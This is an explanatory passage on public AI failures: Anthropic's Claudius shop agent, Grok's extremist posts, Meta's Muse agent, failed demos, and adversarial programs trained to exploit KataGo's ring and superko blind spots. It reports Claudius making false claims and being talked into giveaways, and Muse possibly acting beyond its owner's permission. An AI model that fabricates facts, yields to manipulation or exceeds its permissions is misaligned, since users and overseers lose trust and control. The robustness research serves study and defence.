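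Claudius did not accept an offer of $100 for a six-pack of Irn-Bru, a Scottish soft drink that costs $15 online. It bought tungsten cubes, which staff had asked for as a joke, and sold them below cost. For a time it told customers to pay into an account it had invented. It also gave Anthropic employees a 25% discount. When a customer pointed out that 99% of its customers were employees, Claudius announced a plan to end discounts but offered them again within days.

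Anthropic thought most of the mistakes reflected a lack of good tools and careful instructions. It also speculated that Claude's training as a helpful assistant made it too ready to grant requests. This would be a failure to generalize, because an assistant should usually do what the user asks, but a shopkeeper has to negotiate with customers. Anthropic's staff were also unusually difficult customers, since many immediately tried to make Claudius misbehave.

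Anthropic wrote that it did not understand what had triggered the strangest episode, though it noted that its setup had misled the model in places, for example by presenting Slack messages as email. On 31 March, Claudius referred to a conversation with an Andon Labs employee who did not exist. It then claimed to have signed a contract in person at the home address of the Simpsons, the cartoon family. The next morning it promised to wear a blue blazer and a red tie while delivering goods.

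Anthropic's *Project Vend: Phase two* (2025) partly tests the explanation about tools. Anthropic gave Claudius a customer database, a web browser and a display of what each item had cost, and required it to check prices and delivery times before making an offer. Loss-making weeks largely disappeared, and Anthropic counted the checking procedure among its most effective changes. But the company had also moved to newer models, Claude Sonnet 4 and then 4.5, and its staff had grown tired of haggling. The improvement could have come from the tools, the models or the easier customers.

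Anthropic's attempt to stop the discounts is more informative. It added a second AI agent, Seymour Cash, as Claudius's manager. Discounts fell by about 80% and the number of free items halved, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled in the same period. Cash refused more than 100 requests for lenient treatment of customers and approved about eight times as many. Anthropic pointed out that Cash ran on the same underlying model as Claudius and shared many of its blind spots. AlphaGo's training against copies of itself had a similar limit.

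Customers could also still talk the agents into bad decisions. Both agents were ready to sign a contract to buy onions in January at a price fixed in advance, until an employee told them that a 1958 US law forbids such contracts. Another employee claimed, without evidence, that his whole department had voted for a certain name for the manager, and Claudius then announced that an employee called Mihir was the new chief executive. Reporters at the Wall Street Journal found ways to get goods for free when Anthropic gave them the system to test. The agents had better tools by then and were still gullible, so a lack of tools was at most part of the cause. That makes the explanation about helpfulness more likely, although Anthropic has not compared Claudius with a shopkeeper trained to bargain.

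### What companies leave out

These explanations are best supported where a company reversed a change and the problem went away. When OpenAI restored the old GPT-4o, the flattery fell to its earlier level, which is good evidence that the update was responsible. Readers still depend on the company's judgement about which part of the update was at fault, and they rarely get the data behind it. OpenAI gave percentages for its models' mentions of goblins without the number of responses or datasets. Microsoft gave no count of bad replies in Bing, and Google gave no accuracy rate for AI Overviews.

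Companies also choose which failures to explain in detail, and they don't always give the more harmful ones a fuller explanation. OpenAI's most thorough account is of a verbal tic that the company could joke about. Microsoft's account of Tay, which had insulted people in public, did not reveal how the attack worked.

A company has an interest in naming a cause that sounds already fixed or that is someone else's fault. Lee blamed attackers. Microsoft wrote that users had "prompted/provoked" Bing, and Google mentioned "nonsensical new searches, seemingly aimed at producing erroneous results". These descriptions may be accurate, but a company that opens a product to millions of people should expect some of them to try to break it. Statements that embarrass the company deserve more trust. For example, OpenAI admitted that it had overruled its own testers, and Anthropic admitted that it could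 not explain why Claudius claimed to be a person.

Screenshots shared by the public can also be unreliable. Google said a very large number of AI Overviews screenshots were fake, including some that showed dangerous advice on depression and on smoking in pregnancy that it had never given. It encouraged people to check by running the searches themselves. But a new search can't show what Google displayed a week earlier, and by then the company was removing some answers and changing the system, so only Google could confirm from its records which screenshots were real.

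The explanation for an incident involving Meta's agent Muse changed as more facts came out. In September 2026, days after Muse launched, Matt Robb of Toronto reported that it had agreed on a price for an item he was selling, given the buyer his address and arranged a pickup without his knowledge. Sood (2026), in *This Meta Muse incident is a scary warning about trusting AI agents*, wrote that Meta was investigating and that it was unclear whether Muse had exceeded its permissions. By October, Robb attributed the pickup to a standing message setting, according to EconoTimes' *Meta's Muse Arranged a Pickup After Seller Allowed Marketplace Replies*. He had expected Muse to ask again before inviting anyone. By his account, Muse had acted on a permission that he understood more narrowly.

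Meta employees had meanwhile worried that Muse might be mixing up conversations from different accounts and exposing private data, according to posts described in Reuters' *As Meta bets big on Muse AI agent, early safety mishaps surface* (2026). Mixed-up accounts would be an ordinary fault and would need a different repair from an unclear permission, but the two could look the same to outsiders.

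## Demonstration failures that were not failures to generalize

Outsiders often find it hard to tell whether a failed demonstration was an ordinary fault or a failure to generalize. Four questions help:

1. Would the system have failed in the same way on a task it normally handles well? If so, the cause is probably an ordinary fault.
2. Does the failure disappear when engineers repair something other than the model, such as a server or a line of code? This also suggests an ordinary fault.
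3. Does the failure come back on new inputs that resemble the original one? If it does so after the repair, the model probably did not generalize.
4. Has anyone with access to the system published a cause? Without one, outsiders can seldom answer the other questions and should leave the failure unclassified.

A repair counts only if it leaves the model doing the same job. Microsoft's five-turn limit on Bing doesn't count, because it prevented many strange replies only by ending conversations before the model reached the difficult part. In a system with hand-written rules, "the model" means the part that judges the situation, such as a chess program's evaluation of a position.

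It is more useful to apply "familiar" to the AI's task than to the bug. Every bug that reaches the stage is one the engineers' tests missed, so if an unfamiliar bug were enough, every bug would count as a failure to generalize. An overloaded server, for example, will spoil an answer as readily when the question is familiar to the AI as when it is new.

### Deep Blue's 44th move

In 1997, IBM's chess computer Deep Blue played a six-game rematch against the world champion, Garry Kasparov. Near the end of the first game, it was losing. Murray Campbell, one of its engineers, says in *Kasparov vs. Deep Blue* (Foo, 2014) that the program was calculating a move that would prolong the game as long as possible. At the last second it switched to a move so bad that the team resigned immediately. Ubergizmo (2012) identifies the bad move as the 44th, made with a rook.

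Campbell blamed a bug that made Deep Blue play a random move. According to The Conversation, the bug kept the program from choosing one of the moves it had analysed, and was gone by the second game. The random choice didn't depend on the position and would have been just as arbitrary in one the program knew well, so it is not evidence of how well Deep Blue understood chess.

Campbell suspects that Kasparov looked for a deep plan behind the move and then overestimated the machine. In the second game, Kasparov resigned a position he could have drawn. His aide, Mig Greengard, told Foo that he had asked Kasparov about Campbell's theory and that Kasparov called it ridiculous. Greengard thought a strong, uncomputerlike move in the second game had unsettled Kasparov instead.

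The second game is better evidence about Deep Blue's chess, because the bug had been fixed by then and the program still made the mistake that allowed the draw. Campbell said Deep Blue was very strong but "wasn't that strong". Kasparov had asked for the computer's detailed logs, but IBM released them only after retiring the machine.

### An invalid steering value

In October 2020, a driverless car turned right at the start of a live-streamed lap and hit a concrete wall. A team from the Schaffhausen Institute of Technology was racing it in Roborace, a series for autonomous cars. One of the team's engineers explained the crash on Reddit, and *Here's Why That Autonomous Race Car Crashed Straight Into a Wall* (Stumpf, 2020) collected the comments.

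While a human driver was taking the car to the start line for its autonomous lap, the steering command became NaN ("not a number"), which software produces after an impossible calculation such as dividing zero by zero. The steering locked fully to the right. When the car was later cleared to start, it accelerated normally.

The team had programmed safety checks, but they covered only valid numbers. Under the usual rules of computer arithmetic, the comparison "NaN is greater than the limit" is false, so a check that stops the car when the steering angle is too large would let NaN through. The value appeared on the team's monitors along with about 1,500 others, but the operators were watching the warning flags, which were all green.

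The car's planned path was sound. With its steering locked, the car would have left the road on any circuit, including one it had driven perfectly before. A check for NaN could have stopped it from starting, without changing the path-planning software.

The engineer did not know what had produced the NaN. Engadget's *Roborace engineer explains why a driverless racecar drove into a wall* (2020) quotes a comment written while the team was still examining its logs. If an odd sensor reading on that track set off the calculation, unfamiliar conditions contributed to the crash, much as an unusual merge exposed the lane-drawing bug in MIT's car. But the crash is not evidence that the car misjudged the track.

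### Meta's smart glasses

Two demonstrations of Meta's glasses failed at its Connect event in September 2025. In the first, the chef Jack Mancuso asked Live AI, which answers questions about what the wearer can see, what to do first to make a steak sauce. It kept repeating that he had already combined the base ingredients. Later, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, failed four times to accept a video call through a newer model of the glasses. He blamed the Wi-Fi for both failures.

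Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer, gave different reasons in an Instagram question-and-answer session, which Weatherbed (2025) reported for The Verge in *Meta's failed smart glasses demos had nothing to do with the Wi-Fi*. Mancuso's spoken command started Live AI on every pair of Ray-Ban Meta glasses in the building. Meta had routed Live AI traffic to a development server to isolate the demonstration, but the routing applied to everyone using the building's access points, and the server was overloaded. "We DDoS'd ourselves, basically," Bosworth said, referring to an attack that floods a server with requests.

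Bosworth blamed the missed call on a race condition, a bug that depends on the exact timing of two events. UploadVR's *Meta Explains Why Its Connect Live Demos Failed On-Stage* (2025) recounts that the display went to sleep at the moment the call arrived, which blocked that call and the ones after it. Bosworth said Meta had tested video calls "a hundred times" without seeing this bug, and had since fixed it. If the number is literal, a hundred successful calls rule out only failure rates above about 3%.

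The missed call was an ordinary fault, since connecting a call requires no judgement from an AI model. The failed sauce demonstration is harder to classify. An overload can easily explain a slow or missing reply, but Live AI gave a fluent, wrong one, and Bosworth did not explain why. UploadVR suggests that the failing server may have sent stored replies from a rehearsal, or that Meta had partly faked the demonstration. It is also possible that the model misjudged what was on the table and would have done so without the overload. Fortune (2025) described the AI as misinterpreting the chef's prompts.

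UploadVR's reporter had used Live AI elsewhere and found it worked as described, which makes a general weakness less likely. Meta could have settled the question by repeating the request with the same ingredients on the table and normal server traffic.

Bosworth called both incidents failures of the demonstration, not the product, according to Engadget's *Meta CTO explains the cause of its embarrassing smart glasses demo failures* (2025). That is fair for the rerouted traffic, which existed only for the event, but less fair for the call, because a customer's display can also go to sleep at the wrong moment. The spoken command could also cause trouble outside the event, because Meta's assistant did not recognize its owner's voice, so one person in a room could start another person's glasses.

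### Grok and the outdated instruction

On 8 July 2025, the chatbot Grok praised Adolf Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler" on the social network X. Its developer, xAI, traced this to an update, active for 16 hours, to code "upstream" of the bot. xAI called the cause "independent of the underlying language model" in a statement reproduced in KOST 103.5's *Musk's Grok AI Chatbot Issues Apology For Antisemitic Posts* (2025). The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"* adds that an outdated instruction had been mistakenly included in Grok's system prompt (its standing instructions) and led it to mirror the tone and context of posts on X, even extremist ones.

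The timing supports xAI's explanation. According to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), the update took effect at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July, and the worst posts appeared the next day. xAI then removed the old code, but it also restructured the whole system, so it is unclear which change was responsible for the improvement.

xAI had also updated Grok's public instructions over the 4 July holiday weekend, telling it not to avoid politically incorrect claims. Czopek (2025) concluded in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* that Grok's training and the material it draws on had likely contributed as well. xAI's owner, Elon Musk, wrote on 9 July that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts".

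The phrase "independent of the underlying language model" accurately describes where xAI made the change, but the model still wrote the posts. A NaN in the steering turns a car into the wall whatever is on the track, whereas an instruction to match the tone of a conversation does much more harm in an extremist thread than in a friendly one. The result therefore also depends on how the model handles the thread.

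A researcher at xAI could measure how much the model itself contributed by giving it the same posts with and without the instruction. The researcher could also run this test on another developer's model. If that model refused to echo the extremists, Grok's training was a contributing factor. xAI published Grok's new system prompt, but outsiders would need the old prompt and the July model to run the comparison. On the available evidence, a wrong instruction probably set off Grok's posts but may not fully explain them.

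### Failures without a full explanation

At Computex in 2026, a 4NE1 robot from Neura Robotics brought a Qualcomm circuit board on stage for an executive to show the audience. After the applause, it fell over backwards. The Chinese technology site IT之家's *高通回应“NEURA 4NE-1人形机器人倒地* (2026) reproduces Qualcomm's statement to Tom's Hardware that a brief loss of connection had triggered a controlled shutdown. The company added that the robot had then carried out a "safe collapse" as designed.

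Qualcomm did not identify which connection failed or why. Accounts of the collapse also differ. TechSpot's *Qualcomm's humanoid robot demo went hilariously wrong* (2026) reports a version of the statement in which the robot lowered itself to its knees to protect its surroundings, but TechSpot itself describes the robot "folding backwards on itself like a gymnast". If the robot was supposed to kneel, the shutdown routine may have failed too. Neura's records of the robot's joints and balance could show whether it did.

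TechSpot compares the fall with that of the Russian humanoid AIdol in November 2025. The head of AIdol's company called AIdol's fall a "successful mistake" and "real-time training", descriptions that don't explain why the robot fell.

The delay in OpenAI's Dots demonstration has even less of an explanation. OpenAI introduced the agent at its DevDay conference in San Francisco on 29 September 2026, where Holly Li, who works on ChatGPT, gave a task to an agent nicknamed Dottie. The American Bazaar's *OpenAI’s new AI agent has a ‘slow morning’* (2026) reports that she asked about the previous night's user testing. Dottie acknowledged the request, was silent for about ten seconds and, when Li asked again, replied that it was still checking. IT之家's *尴尬时刻：OpenAI全天候智能体dots首次公开演示卡壳* (2026) says instead that the task was to prepare the launch of a fictional music app.

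Neither account gives a cause, and OpenAI does not appear to have published one. A slow connection or a busy server could explain the delay. The agent could also have been working normally on a task that takes longer than ten seconds, since such agents are built to work while their users are away. A short silence is too little evidence of a reliability problem in autonomous AI, though The American Bazaar took the incident to illustrate one.

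Dots did better in a hands-on test by Casey Newton of Platformer. According to *OpenAI Unveils Dots, a Paid Work-Focused AI Agent, at Dev Day*, Newton's agent declined an invitation that clashed with his schedule and answered a bookkeeper's questions. It also helped complete an insurance form by finding the lease and researching city websites. Limited testing by one person can't explain the pause on stage, but it makes it less likely that Dots fails at office work in general.

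### A defeat without a malfunction

A program can also lose in public when nothing has gone wrong. In July 2026, Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked Go player, beat the program KataGo by two games to one in Seoul. Unlike Lee Sedol when he beat AlphaGo, Shin started each game with two extra stones on the board, worth about 17 points according to *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026) in the Guangzhou newspaper 羊城晚报. He had five hours of thinking time per game and then 30 seconds a move. KataGo had 20 seconds a move and had to stop calculating while Shin was thinking.

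Shin won the second game by 4.5 points (천, 2026, *'인류 대표' 신진서, 2점으로 AI 뛰어넘었다…혈투 끝에 4집반승*) and the third by 11.5 (강, 2026, *신진서, 바둑 AI 카타고 꺾고 역전승…'2승 1패'*). If the two-stone handicap was worth 17 points, KataGo made up about 12.5 points in the second game and 5.5 in the third. It outplayed Shin in both games, but each ended before it could make up the full handicap.

None of these reports mentions an exploit like those adversarial programs have used to beat KataGo. Shin lost the first game badly after an early move he hadn't expected. In the second, he chose a long opening sequence that settled much of the board at once and left KataGo less room to recover. He then defended his lead, though he told reporters that he had thought he was losing in the middle of the game.

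Handicap games might still be a weak point for KataGo if it had trained only on even games. A program that starts far behind may rate every move as nearly hopeless, and AlphaGo played badly in that state. *KataGo new run*, by KataGo's developer, lightvector, describes adding a small share of self-play games in which the side that searches more deeply starts behind in stones or points. The network receives a signal indicating which side it is playing, and learns to complicate the game as the stronger side and keep it simple as the weaker one.

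The training changed how the program played. In games with a large handicap, it no longer began by invading all four corners, an opening that lightvector guessed had made things too easy for the weaker player. An earlier version had already become popular online for its handicap play, according to *Updates and a New Run*, a post on the trading firm Jane Street's technology blog.

KataGo had therefore trained on handicap positions, though they were a small part of its training. Those games still differed from the match, because the weaker side was KataGo itself with less time to search. KataGo could learn which positions are difficult for that weaker version, but these may not be the ones that are difficult for Shin. Still, the simplest reading of the match is that two stones roughly cancelled KataGo's advantage under those time limits.

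### Videos that left out the failures

A company that records a demonstration can cut the failures before publishing it. In October 2016, Tesla released a video of a Model X driving through California streets and parking itself. According to the opening text, the car was driving itself and the person in the driver's seat was there only for legal reasons.

Ashok Elluswamy, Tesla's director of Autopilot software, testified in July 2022 about how Tesla made the video, in a lawsuit over a fatal crash. Reuters reported his testimony in January 2023. Tesla had made a three-dimensional map of the route beforehand, and its customers' cars could not rely on such a map. Drivers had to take over during practice runs, and one test car hit a fence in Tesla's car park while trying to park itself. Elluswamy said the video was meant to portray what Tesla could build into the system, not what customers could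 use in 2016.

A single clean run is weak evidence when the company can choose which run to publish. If a car completes a route without help one time in ten, the chance of at least one clean run in 20 independent attempts is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. The practice runs would have been far more informative than the finished video. The route was also extremely familiar, so even an honest record of every attempt would have revealed little about how the car would perform on other roads.

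Google's December 2023 video of its Gemini model misrepresented the task the model had performed rather than its success rate. In the video, Gemini appeared to watch a person draw and play hand games, and to comment in real time. Google disclosed in the video's description that it had shortened the delays and the model's answers. After Bloomberg asked about the video, Google confirmed that it had given the model written prompts and still images from the footage.

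In one scene, a person made the gestures of rock, paper, scissors, and Gemini appeared to recognize the game unaided. The real prompt contained pictures of the three gestures and a hint that they belonged to a game. Someone had already picked out the important moments, which is a large part of understanding live video. Gemini may well have answered every prompt correctly, but its answers were not evidence that it could follow a moving scene. Google had published the prompts in a blog post at the time of the launch, so a careful reader could discover the difference within days. Viewers of Tesla's video waited about five years, until The New York Times reported in December 2021 that Tesla had mapped the route in advance and that a car had crashed during filming. Elluswamy's testimony became public more than a year after that.

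## Controlled experiments that reproduce the failures

Researchers running a controlled experiment count every attempt, unlike the makers of a promotional video, and can change one condition at a time to see whether a failure disappears. Go suits this method because two programs can play thousands of games under identical conditions. Anyone can download KataGo, the open-source program that Shin Jin-seo played in 2026, along with versions saved throughout its training.

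KataGo learns by self-play, so it can also be used to test Silver's prediction that self-play corrects a program's delusions. If he was right, a program that has played itself for years should make few large errors that a weak opponent could exploit. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained adversaries to look for such errors in KataGo, which they chose because they expected it to be unusually hard to exploit.

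### Training a program to beat KataGo

The adversary could only place stones or pass, like any other player. Wang and colleagues froze KataGo, so it could not learn from its losses. They let the adversary's search query KataGo's network but did not use the network's weights, the internal numbers that training adjusts.

In self-play, a program searches as if its opponent would choose the same moves it would. That assumption is wrong when the opponent is a different program, so the researchers changed the adversary's tree search. In each simulated line of play, the search worked much like AlphaGo's on the adversary's turns but took moves from KataGo's own policy network on KataGo's turns. The adversary could therefore find plans that worked against KataGo in particular, even if they would not have fooled a human beginner. The researchers trained the adversary only on its own moves so that it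 would not just learn to imitate KataGo.

The adversary started with random weights and would have lost every game to a full-strength opponent, so the researchers first had it play an early, weak version of KataGo. Each time its win rate passed a threshold, they switched to a later version or, once they had reached the latest, gave KataGo more time to search.

To test whether KataGo had a blind spot, the researchers looked for an adversary that beats KataGo but loses to amateur humans, even though KataGo beats the best humans. Both of the adversaries they trained did this. Only a specific weakness in KataGo can easily explain that result, whereas a high win rate against KataGo could also come from a program that played better Go.

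The first adversary won by exploiting a scoring technicality. A game of Go ends when both players pass, and KataGo had trained under a scoring rule for computers that counts the board as it stands, so an area with a few doomed enemy stones in it earns nothing until its owner captures them. The adversary left such stones in KataGo's territory. KataGo passed before capturing them, the adversary passed as well, and the game ended with the adversary ahead. This worked in 99.9% of games when KataGo played without search.

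Training that adversary took the equivalent of about 20 days on one V100, a data-centre processor, while training KataGo took more than 15,000. The researchers then added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing while a pass could still change the result. The adversary lost all 1,000 games against this version, and the researchers started again.

### The ring

The second adversary found what the researchers call the cyclic attack. A connected group of stones stays on the board as long as it touches at least one empty point, called a liberty. The adversary builds a small group and lets KataGo surround it with stones that join into a large ring. The adversary then surrounds the ring and fills its liberties one by one. KataGo usually has time to save the ring but plays elsewhere, and the adversary captures the whole ring.

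| KataGo's search per move | Games | Won by the adversary |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 visits | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million visits | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million visits | 50 | 72% |

A visit is one of the simulations described for AlphaGo. With 4,096 visits, KataGo is much stronger than any human. Searching more helps, but it is not a practical fix, because ten million visits take more than an hour per move on a very good home computer. The last row is also imprecise, since 36 wins in 50 games are consistent with a true win rate from about 58% to 84%.

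The adversary used only 600 visits per move, and more visits did not raise its win rate, so it does not seem to have won by reading further ahead than KataGo.

KataGo's estimated chance of winning stayed above 99% for most of a typical lost game and often collapsed just one move before the capture, so it did not serve as a warning. AlphaGo's estimate in its lost game had also been too high, but less extreme.

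Kellin Pelrine, one of the researchers and a Go expert, learned the attack by studying the adversary's games. Without a computer's help, he won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo program on a public Go server. He also won after giving the program nine extra stones. Shin, a far stronger player, needed two extra stones to beat a later version of KataGo playing ordinary Go.

Other people have since used the attack against several other leading programs. The trained adversary also won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo without training against either. Those rates are low, but the adversary loses to amateurs, and its search was still predicting KataGo's moves rather than those of its actual opponents.

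Enthusiasts and professionals had been playing and studying with KataGo since 2019, and as far as Wang and colleagues know, none of them had exploited the weakness. This is probably because people trying to play well seldom play like the adversary, whose strategy is terrible against anyone who understands it. A champion exposed a weakness in AlphaGo within four games by playing brilliantly, but finding KataGo's took an opponent that was not trying to play well.

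The result is evidence against Silver's prediction, because self-play made KataGo far stronger than any human but left it with an error that a person can learn to exploit. It doesn't quite refute the prediction, because KataGo is a different system from AlphaZero, though it trains in a similar way, and Silver was describing a trend over decades of growing computing power.

### Training on examples of the attack

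In December 2022, David Wu, who develops KataGo and posts as lightvector, responded to the attack by starting 0.08% of the program's self-play games from positions in which it was already under way. He later raised the share to a few tenths of a percent. The original adversary soon stopped winning. It lost all 50 games against a network from May 2023, even though KataGo was using only 32 visits per move.

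Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary for about 1,155 more processor-days against the improved networks. The adversary won 47% of 400 games against the May 2023 network at 4,096 visits, still capturing rings but in a slightly different way.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, followed this up with a systematic study of three defences. Several of the researchers had worked on the original attack. They thought Go should be an easy case, since the program is already superhuman, its opponent has few possible actions, and the first weakness to repair was known and easy to describe. They trained new adversaries against each defence:

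| Defence | KataGo-style program's search per move | Won by a new ring-capturing adversary |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-made positions, December 2023 network | 4,096 visits | 65% |
| Hand-made positions, May 2024 network | 65,536 visits | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence, last adversary in the series | 65,536 visits | 42% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence, separately trained adversary | 512 visits | 81% |
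| Nine rounds of attack and defence, separately trained adversary | 4,096 visits | 4% |
| A different type of network | 65,536 visits | 78% |

The top two rows concern Wu's own defence. By the end of 2023, KataGo had trained on ring positions more than twice as much as the May 2023 network had, and it never lost to the original adversary. Retuning that adversary raised its win rate from 0% back up to 92% and took only 8% of the computing power used for the defence.

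A retuned adversary's win rate depends heavily on how long KataGo searches. *Beyond the Board*, the team's plain-language account, reports that the adversary that won 65% of games at 4,096 visits won only 27% at 65,536. Wu added positions from this attack to KataGo's training in February 2024. Tseng and colleagues then retuned the adversary again, and it beat the May 2024 network in most games even at 65,536 visits, with a larger, more elongated ring.

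### A gift of two stones

The team also found an attack that doesn't involve rings. They took an early version of the original adversary, from before it had learned to use rings, and trained it against the December 2023 network with 6% of the computing power used to train KataGo. It won 91% of games when KataGo used 512 visits per move.

This attack depends on the superko rule, which forbids a move that would recreate an earlier position of the whole board. KataGo needlessly lets the adversary capture two stones, playing as if it could then capture one back, but superko makes that recapture illegal. *Adversarial policies in Go*, the project's website, explains that the adversary sets up the exchange to bring one of its own dead groups back to life.

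KataGo had trained with superko, and one of its network's inputs marks the moves that the rule forbids. In a discussion of *Beyond the Board*, Wu reported that the network's raw predictions for these positions did not change when he changed the superko rule. He pointed out that the rule makes no difference in almost all positions, and that the same arrangement of stones appears fairly often in ordinary games, where it is harmless. His best guess is that the network learned to treat the arrangement as harmless and never learned the exception.

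The network relied on a shortcut that its training almost never penalized. The trap is only two or three moves deep, so a longer search usually finds it, and the gift attack fails against high visit counts more easily than the ring attacks do.

### Nine rounds of attack and defence

Wu had chosen his training positions largely by hand. For their second defence, Tseng and colleagues automated the process. They trained KataGo against the original adversary until its results stopped improving, then trained the adversary against the hardened KataGo, and continued in this way for nine rounds. In each round KataGo played 18% of its games against the latest adversary and the rest against itself, to preserve its normal play.

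Each time, KataGo soon won more than 95% of games against the adversary it was training on, using 256 visits per move, and it could still beat the earlier ones. It rarely reached 100%, though, which is odd for a superhuman program facing an opponent that any decent amateur can beat.

The last adversary in the series still won 42% of games at 65,536 visits, after training with 26% of the computing power used to train KataGo. But KataGo had not yet trained against that adversary, and one could argue that another round would have been enough. An attacker from outside the series is a fairer test. The team trained one from the early version that had not learned about rings, without exposing it to any of the intermediate KataGos. This attacker rediscovered the ring and won 81% of games at 512 visits, after training with under 5% of the defender's computing power.

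The same adversary won only 4% of games at 4,096 visits, and further training did not help. The original adversary had easily kept winning as KataGo searched more. The nine rounds therefore made KataGo considerably harder to beat, at least for an attacker starting from scratch.

People see these attacks as one trick with small changes to the ring's size and position or to the stones inside it. A beginner who has understood the danger once can avoid all of them. KataGo, which otherwise plays better than any living person, learned to handle each variation it trained on and then failed on the next. On Chollet's scale, this is arguably a failure of local generalization, the most limited kind of generalization.

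Tseng and colleagues think training against a large enough collection of attacks might eventually fix the weakness, because defending against a known attack takes relatively little computing power. Over the nine rounds, training adversaries to find attacks took 18 times as much computing power as training KataGo to resist them.

### Does the network's design cause the error?

KataGo's network is convolutional, so most of its layers combine information only from neighbouring points. Information about a stone on one side of the board must pass through many layers to reach the other side. Wu had proposed that such a network learns a local method for judging whether a group is safe, and that this method fails on large rings.

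Counting liberties illustrates how that could happen. Suppose a group forms a line, and each stone adds its own liberties to the total it receives from the stone before it and passes the sum along. The last stone then has the correct total. If the line closes into a ring, there is no last stone, so the sum can go round again and count the same liberties twice. After five trips, a ring with one liberty left, which the opponent can capture at once, would appear to have five.

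Wang and colleagues had found some support for the idea that the closed ring itself matters. They compared KataGo's internal activity on two positions that differed by a single stone, which either completed the ring or broke it. Activity was similar through the network's 25th layer, but a few parts of the 26th responded very differently. Training on ring positions changed those same parts. These results locate the difference inside the network but do not show that the network counts anything twice.

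To test whether convolution causes the failure, Tseng and colleagues built a network without it, using a vision transformer, in which every point can exchange information with every other point in a single layer. They trained it entirely on games it played against itself. With enough search it beat professional players in two games out of three, and *Adversarial policies in Go* rates it just short of superhuman at 32,768 visits.

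A retuned adversary won 78% of games against the transformer at 65,536 visits. The original adversary, which had trained only against KataGo, still won 2.5% of games when the transformer used 512 visits. The transformer also misjudged rings on boards as small as 11 by 11, where distance is unlikely to be the problem. The weakness therefore does not require convolution. However, the team's transformer had only 16 layers, and they acknowledge that a much deeper one might do better.

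The network's design may still affect how bad the weakness is. Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, built a network that alternates convolutional and transformer layers. They compared it with a purely convolutional network of the same depth on 24 games supplied by Wang's team. The "attack probability", as they call it, was 70% for the convolutional network and 24% for theirs.

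That is an improvement against a fixed set of attacks, but so was Wu's first defence, which failed as soon as somebody retuned the adversary. Ju and colleagues did not train a new adversary against their network. Their comparison is more interesting as evidence that self-play cannot be the whole explanation either, because both networks had learned from a million games between strong human players and the convolutional one was still badly vulnerable.

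### Too few rings to learn from

Humans and self-play programs both rarely build large rings in danger of capture, and Wu considers this scarcity a central part of the problem. The success of his first repair fits that view. If fewer than one training game in a thousand was enough to change KataGo's judgement of the known attack, such positions must have been very rare before.

Scarcity matters more because rings are exceptions to rules that otherwise work. In Go Magic's interview *David Wu on Building KataGo* (2026), Wu gives the example of eyes, the enclosed empty points that keep a group alive. Players usually judge whether an eye is real by the four points diagonal to it. If the opponent holds two or more of them, they consider the eye false, meaning it will not save the group. But in a group that loops back on itself, two eyes that look false can both be real. Human players get this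 wrong at first too, but they generally understand it after an explanation and a few examples.

Rings also vary widely. A ring can be large or small, with a big eye, a small one or none. The group inside it may be dead, alive or undecided, and the ring may be racing to capture another group outside. Ten such features with only two settings each would make 1,024 combinations. In the discussion of *Beyond the Board*, Wu argued that ordinary Go fights are just as varied, but that self-play explores them thoroughly and what the network learns from them does not carry over well enough to rings. An adversary settles on the first one or two combinations that work, because it gains nothing by looking for more.

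Tseng and colleagues emphasize the opponent more than the number of positions. A program that only plays a copy of itself, with the same strength and approach, may gain little from exploring unusual play. The two explanations are compatible, since a lack of exploration would be one reason for the lack of rings.

The KataGo experiments also support one of Aja Huang's tentative explanations for AlphaGo's lost game, that the program had seen too few similar positions in training. They show that such a shortage can cause mistakes in programs of the same type, but they cannot confirm that it caused AlphaGo's mistake, which involved a different kind of position.

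### KataGo in 2026

The newest network that Tseng and colleagues attacked dates from May 2024, and KataGo has changed a great deal since. According to its training log, KataGo first released a version with transformer support on 29 July 2026 and began using transformers for self-play in late August. The project describes the transformer models as stronger and more efficient than all its earlier models.

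Nobody appears to have published a similar attack on these networks, so it is unknown whether a retuned adversary would still beat them. The project's strength ratings can't be used to tell, because they come entirely from games between KataGo networks, which would rarely expose a weakness they all share. Tseng's vision transformer is a reason to doubt that the new design alone would fix the problem, though that program was much weaker.

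Wu told Go Magic that KataGo now correctly judges the vast majority of the ring positions it used to get wrong. But he called the underlying problem "still unsolved", because some combination of features will always be missing from the examples. Although Go Magic published the interview in March 2026, the interviewer describes the research as a year or two old, so the conversation may have taken place earlier. It does not cover the transformers that came later in 2026.

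### AlphaStar and its exploiters

DeepMind had run into the limits of self-play several years earlier, in the video game StarCraft II. Two players gather resources, build armies and try to destroy each other, and neither can see what the other is doing without sending units to look. In January 2019, DeepMind's *AlphaStar* reported that the program of the same name had beaten two professionals, Dario "TLO" Wünsch and Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz, by five games to none each.

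AlphaStar was a group of programs, or agents, that began by imitating human games and then trained for 14 days by playing each other in what DeepMind called a league. In the ten recorded games, the agents could read everything visible on the map at once, without moving a camera as a human has to.

MaNa then played one more game, live, against a new agent that did have to move the camera, and won. *AlphaStar AI goes 10-1 against human pros in demonstration*, a report on a StarCraft community site, describes how the agent massed one type of unit, the Stalker, and how MaNa scouted carefully, saw this and built an overpowering army of Immortals, a heavier unit.

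DeepMind described the new agent as a prototype with only seven days of training. The short training may explain the loss, as may the camera or the five earlier games in which MaNa could get used to AlphaStar's play. Nobody can separate these causes because several things changed at once and there was only one game.

DeepMind compared agents with and without the camera. On its internal scale, the camera version was almost as strong, with a rating above 7,000, well above either professional's level. This suggests that the camera was not much of a handicap. But the rating came from games inside the league, so, like KataGo's ratings, it measured success against related agents. The agent with that rating lost to a human who built a suitable army.

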